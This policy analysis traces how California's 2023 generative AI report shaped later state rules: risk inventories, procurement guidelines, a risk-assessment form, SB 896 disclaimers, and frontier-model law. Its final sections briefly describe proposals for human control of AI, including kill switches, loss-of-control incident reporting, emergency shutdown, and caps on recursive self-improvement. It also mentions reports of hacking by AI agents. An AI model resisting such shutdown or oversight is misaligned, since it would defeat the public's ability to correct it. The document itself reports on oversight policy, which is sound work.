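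The Static Risk Assessment uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to assign a score from 1 to 5. People who score 5 are barred from two programs that let prisoners finish their sentences in the community, and they face stricter supervision on parole. Corrections staff cannot change an automated score, and a person who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. Staff can override the recommendations of the other two corrections tools. The 2023 team asked for human review only where generative AI was involved, so its advice did not cover the Static Risk Assessment, which leaves staff less room to disagree than any other system in the inventory.

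KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the department attributes the rise from none to six to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. That explanation is weaker than it seems, because staff interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could remove systems that didn't belong on the list, and agencies did withdraw seven, but they could not uncover a system at an agency that had answered no. Agencies could add systems after the first deadline, but the inventory does not show whether any did. The legal definition was the same in both years, and some of the tools were many years old. The corrections and employment departments probably read the definition differently the second time, after a year in which the press had named their systems.

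Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. Caltrans withdrew its traffic tool and a road-safety tool because they inform general research and make no determination about any individual. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal is more doubtful. It withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling," arguing that the system only compiles data and is therefore exempt. But data analytics and statistical modeling are two of the methods the law expressly covers. The Department of Technology agreed with all seven decisions.

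Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law argue in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* that the law depends entirely on self-reporting, with no verification or penalty. When they requested the data behind the first inventory, they received a spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They also name two systems missing from the second inventory. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other predicts risks for people on Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, and whether they use too few services. The home care system seems to fit the definition easily. It is less clear whether the Medi-Cal system does, because that depends on what officials do with the predictions.

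Their broader objection is that disclosure makes automated decisions seem normal and does little to limit them. The second inventory is more useful than they suggest, because it publishes the consequences of a risk score of 5 where a legislator or a prisoner's lawyer can find them. But they are right about verification. The department could compare agencies' answers with the state's software contracts, which would at least identify the agencies worth questioning. Porat objects that a contract does not show whether or how an agency uses a tool, but that is a reason to ask the agency.

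The inventory also omits the State University's contract for ChatGPT, the tax call-center assistant, and Poppy. This may not be an error, because a general assistant that drafts text is not a decision system under the law. But it can become part of one if an employee asks it whether an applicant qualifies. A list of systems will tend to miss this risk, because the risk depends on how someone uses the tool each time.

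The 2023 order also required a separate inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI in the executive branch, which might fill some of the gap. CalMatters asked for a copy in 2025, but the Department of Technology refused to release it, and its security chief called disclosure an unnecessary security risk.

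## The rules and laws that followed

Three later documents reuse wording from the 2023 report: the state's March 2024 purchasing guidelines, the form agencies use to assess the risk of a generative tool, and the findings at the start of SB 896, a 2024 law. Most of the other rules for state agencies carry out the 2023 order and would probably be much the same without the report. California's laws on companies that build the most powerful models have a different origin.

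### From interim rules to permanent ones

The team meant its interim rules for staff to last only until the state finished its guidelines on generative AI. The California Government Operations Agency's *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024) came out on 21 March 2024. The agency wrote that they "build upon" the report, and EPIC, a privacy-research group, describes them the same way in *California Issues New Generative AI Procurement Guidelines* (2024). The guidelines were also temporary, since the state planned a final policy for 2025.

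The guidelines reprint the report's table of tasks for generative AI, with credit and a few changes, to show purchasing staff where a vendor might include generative AI in a bid without being asked. The report had used the table to illustrate what agencies might gain. An agency that buys AI as part of another purchase must make an executive responsible for monitoring it and send its leaders and purchasing staff to training. An agency that sets out to buy a generative tool must also identify the need, assess the risks and test the tool before release.

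The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024), issued the day the guidelines came out, went further on the same concern by requiring every request for bids to make vendors identify any generative AI in their offer. The report had named undisclosed AI in vendors' products as a risk, but the letter presents its directives as part of carrying out the order.

Some of the report's weaker ideas also remained. The guidelines' training plan includes a lesson comparing conventional and generative AI, and another that teaches technical staff to prevent model collapse.

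The California Department of Technology first released its risk-assessment form, SIMM 5305-F, in January 2024. Agencies must complete it for every generative AI system they buy, renew or build. The current version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), links to the report and repeats several of its general sentences almost word for word.

The interim rules fared unevenly in the form:

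- **Checking output.** Human verification is now a mandatory safeguard for tools that rate moderate or high risk.
- **Free chatbots.** The interim ban on entering residents' data had no exceptions. The form requires a risk assessment when a free tool handles state data, which implies that an agency could approve one. It requires no assessment when staff enter no state data, although a department's own acceptable-use policy may still forbid the tool.
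- **Disclosure.** Agencies must explain how a moderate- or high-risk system will tell people that they are dealing with AI. Generated images and videos must credit the tool even after heavy editing.
- **Paraphrasing.** The mandatory safeguards do not include it. This is a small loss, because rewording a mistake does not correct it, and nobody can paraphrase a chatbot's answer before the resident reads it.

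The final policies took effect on 20 February 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025), which announced them, cites the 2023 order, SB 896 and two other laws, but not the report. Agencies must run trials in a state-approved test environment, keep track of high-risk generative AI and publish information about the data used to train their systems. The policies also narrow the disclosure rule for vendors, which now applies only when generative AI is part of what the state is buying or has a "material impact" on risk, function or performance. This is sensible because so much office software contains some AI, but it requires someone to judge which impacts are material.

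### The same three levels, measured differently

The form keeps the report's low, moderate and high risk levels but assigns them differently. The report defined high risk by the decision at stake. The form has separate ratings for the damage a security breach could do, the kind of data and the use, and the whole system gets the highest of the three. A tool with a low breach rating and a moderate use rating is still high-risk if it processes confidential data.

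A tool that only corrects the grammar of letters is therefore high-risk if the letters contain personal information. Yet the form lists eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance, the decisions that worried the 2023 team, as an example of moderate risk. In practice, a tool for these assessments would nearly always be rated high-risk because it would handle personal data, not because a family might lose its home.

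A tool that supports decisions without using personal data can be rated low risk if a qualified expert verifies its output against the original source. The rating then depends on how well the expert checks. The second part of the form asks about effects on housing, jobs, credit and the other areas in Assembly Bill 302, the state's law on high-risk systems. But the agency chooses the risk level before it gets to that question, and an agency with a low-rated tool never reaches it.

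The form fills one gap in the report, which had left agencies to decide for themselves what separated low risk from moderate risk. It also seems stricter than officials were about the first pilots. It lists customer-service tools that give tax recommendations as an example of moderate risk, so the tax call-center assistant, which officials rated low-risk in 2024, would probably be rated at least moderate today.

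The same 20 safeguards are mandatory for moderate-risk and high-risk tools. Many concern security and data, such as encryption, multi-factor login and a ban on using the state's data to train commercial models. The list omits two of the report's best suggestions, which were red-teaming high-risk tools and comparing work done with and without the tool for moderate-risk ones. An agency could satisfy every item and still not know whether the tool improves anything. Residents cannot check the risk ratings because completed forms are confidential.

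### What the order required, and when it arrived

The 2023 order, reproduced on the State of California's *Executive order* page, set dates for the main rules. The delivery dates below come from the state's announcements and its list of reports.

| Product | Deadline in the order | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on purchasing, use and training | January 2024 | 21 March 2024 |
| Guidelines on effects on vulnerable communities | July 2024 | December 2024 |
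| Updated project approval and contract terms | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Criteria for effects on the state workforce | 1 January 2025 | July 2025 |

All four were late, by a few weeks to about six months. The delay to the guidelines on vulnerable communities probably mattered most, because under the order agencies were supposed to use them when deciding "whether and how" to deploy a tool. By December 2024, the time planned for testing the first pilots, including the translation project, had already passed.

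### SB 896

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, on 29 September 2024. The law combines the report's second and third findings into a single finding that generative AI makes valuable uses possible but "raises novel risks compared to conventional AI". It then lists the same threatened areas as the report, from democratic processes to the economy. It also repeats the report's warning that AI can amplify biases "built into our society", along with a long list of the groups to consider. It leaves out the report's first finding, that the state needs to take a different approach to generative AI.

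Another of the law's findings comes from the preamble to the 2023 order. Legislators changed the order's call for "measured guardrails" against malicious uses to "proactive guardrails" and added violations of privacy to the list of dangers. But findings only record why a legislature acted, and the duties in the rest of the law are less strict than this language suggests.

The law requires the Department of Technology to update the 2023 report "as needed" to respond to significant developments. The order had already required regular reassessment. The law gives that duty a firmer legal basis but drops the word "regularly". Neither the state's reports page nor the California Government Operations Agency page on the order lists an update. The California State Assembly (2026) recorded a report on generative AI trials from the agency in May 2026, but the agency submitted it under the 2025 budget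 act. The law does not require the department to publish an update, so an unpublished one may exist. If none exists, the department would struggle to argue that no update has been needed since November 2023.

The most concrete duty concerns messages to the public. When an agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, it must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. The form of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

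| Medium | Where the disclaimer goes |
|---|---|
| Letters and emails | Prominently at the start |
| Chatbots and other continuous online exchanges | On display throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

This requirement is narrower than the report's interim rule, which covered any generated content and also called for a plain-language account of AI's part in a service. The requirement is binding, though the act sets no penalty. The word "directly" makes its scope somewhat unclear. A state chatbot that answers questions about benefits clearly needs a label, but the tax call-center assistant probably does not, because the taxpayer hears only a person.

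An earlier draft would have done much more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896* (2024), the July 2024 version told agencies to produce a benefits-and-risks report and specified its contents, mostly in the order's own words. It also required:

- guidelines on purchasing and on vulnerable communities
- an inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI, with a senior manager in charge at each agency
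- test environments that measured job displacement and ways to reduce harm, as well as benefits
- staff training and criteria for judging effects on state workers

The draft involved the state's privacy regulator in several of these tasks, and its labeling requirement covered direct communication with a person on any subject. Legislators may have made the cuts to save money, or because they saw little point in ordering work that the administration was already doing. Open resistance does not explain the cuts, since the bill had passed the Senate 38–0 and the committee listed no opposition.

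The cuts matter because a later governor can withdraw an executive order, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The labels and the duty to update the report will remain in law, but SB 896 does not write the order's separate inventory of generative AI into law. Assembly Bill 302 provides for an inventory of high-risk systems, but its annual reporting requirement expires in 2029.

### Threats to infrastructure

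Section 2 of the 2023 order required the analysis of threats to infrastructure. The analysis did not result from the report, which only mentions that it was coming. The order gave the state's cybersecurity and threat-assessment centers until March 2024 to study how generative AI could endanger the energy system, including through attacks that cause mass casualties. The centers had to brief the governor in secret and make public recommendations where appropriate.

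Those recommendations had to cover how to test AI systems for "unintended behavior" and keep them "under effective human control". The order went further on this point than the 2023 report it commissioned, which has little on AI that acts against its operators' wishes.

SB 896 extended the analysis from energy to all critical infrastructure, but required it only "as appropriate" and dropped the specific instructions on testing and human control. The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a high-level summary every year. Newsom (2024) wrote in a signing message that the office had been working with leading AI companies on energy risks, and told it to study water next and communications soon after.

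It is unclear whether legislators have received the yearly summary. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page lists nine reports for 2025, on subjects such as earthquake warnings and emergency calls, but none has a title matching the summary. The office may have sent one without posting it. According to the Governor of California (2026), the state has also updated its general cybersecurity plan to deal with AI-enabled attacks. That plan is for defending agencies and does not replace a report on what the risk analysis found.

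### Buying power and workers' rights

Executive Order N-5-26, signed on 30 March 2026, continues the purchasing side of the 2023 order, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The earlier rules mostly told agencies how to examine a product, while the new order focuses on the company selling it. Two state departments had until 28 July to recommend certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their policies and safeguards. The state's chief information security officer also had to review federal decisions that label companies supply-chain risks, according to the law-firm alert *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026). That review is relevant to the state's agreement with Anthropic.

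Commentators disagreed about the order's force. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argued that it had finally made AI guardrails enforceable. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called it "legally modest", which is more accurate. The order called for recommendations that the state may adopt, and a company that doesn't want state contracts can ignore any certification that results. But California is a large customer, so demanding certifications could put real pressure on companies.

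The worker protections that Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 apply to employers generally. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that employers may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and may not use workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. The governor's office traces these laws to a May 2026 order on AI and work, and the state's labor federation credits workers' demands, but neither mentions the 2023 report.

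The report warned of job losses, but it proposed retraining and help finding new work, not limits on employers. The rule on dismissals is more like the report's advice on public benefits, where it recommended a human reviewer. The rule may have the same weakness as that advice if a manager can comply by approving whatever the software recommends.

Other bills in the same package address dangers described in the report. One makes clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people, after the report had warned of fake public comments in bulk. Another requires gene-synthesis companies to check their customers, which relates to the report's warning about AI-assisted biological weapons. Many others had raised both concerns by 2026, so the overlap is weak evidence that the report influenced the bills.

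### Why frontier-model law has other roots

The 2023 report covered the California government's own use of AI and gave the state no plan for regulating the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. When Newsom signed SB 896, he also vetoed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on those companies. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) mentions that veto of "tougher rules" while reporting his later change of course.

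In 2024 Newsom convened a group of outside experts to work on the problem instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, their study, appeared in June 2025. It used empirical research, historical analysis, modeling, and simulations to build a framework for policymaking. The resulting law, *SB 53*, came later that year. Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 describes it as building on the experts' recommendations.

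SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers send the Office of Emergency Services their incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office also analyses threats to infrastructure under SB 896, so it handles work from two lines of policy that began separately.

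Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, responded partly to the reports of hacking by AI agents. Its preamble says the 2023 order was meant to identify risks to "individuals, communities, state government, and state workers", which was the task of the 2023 report. It then lists purchasing guidelines, guidelines on vulnerable communities, workforce reports and pilots as products of the 2023 order, but omits the benefits-and-risks report. This may be an oversight, but the report was not needed for the new order, because the order's proposals concern developers and start from SB 53.

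The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess four possible changes to the law:

- independent inspectors based inside large AI companies
- independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- a wider definition of reportable incidents, to include loss of control over a model

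The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, went further. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state itself should set baseline standards for AI companies, and independent testing should cover training and development as well as release. The state should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

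Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the recommendations. California does not yet have the shutdown authority that the announcement labels "NEW". The order called for possible amendments to state law, which the Legislature would have to pass.
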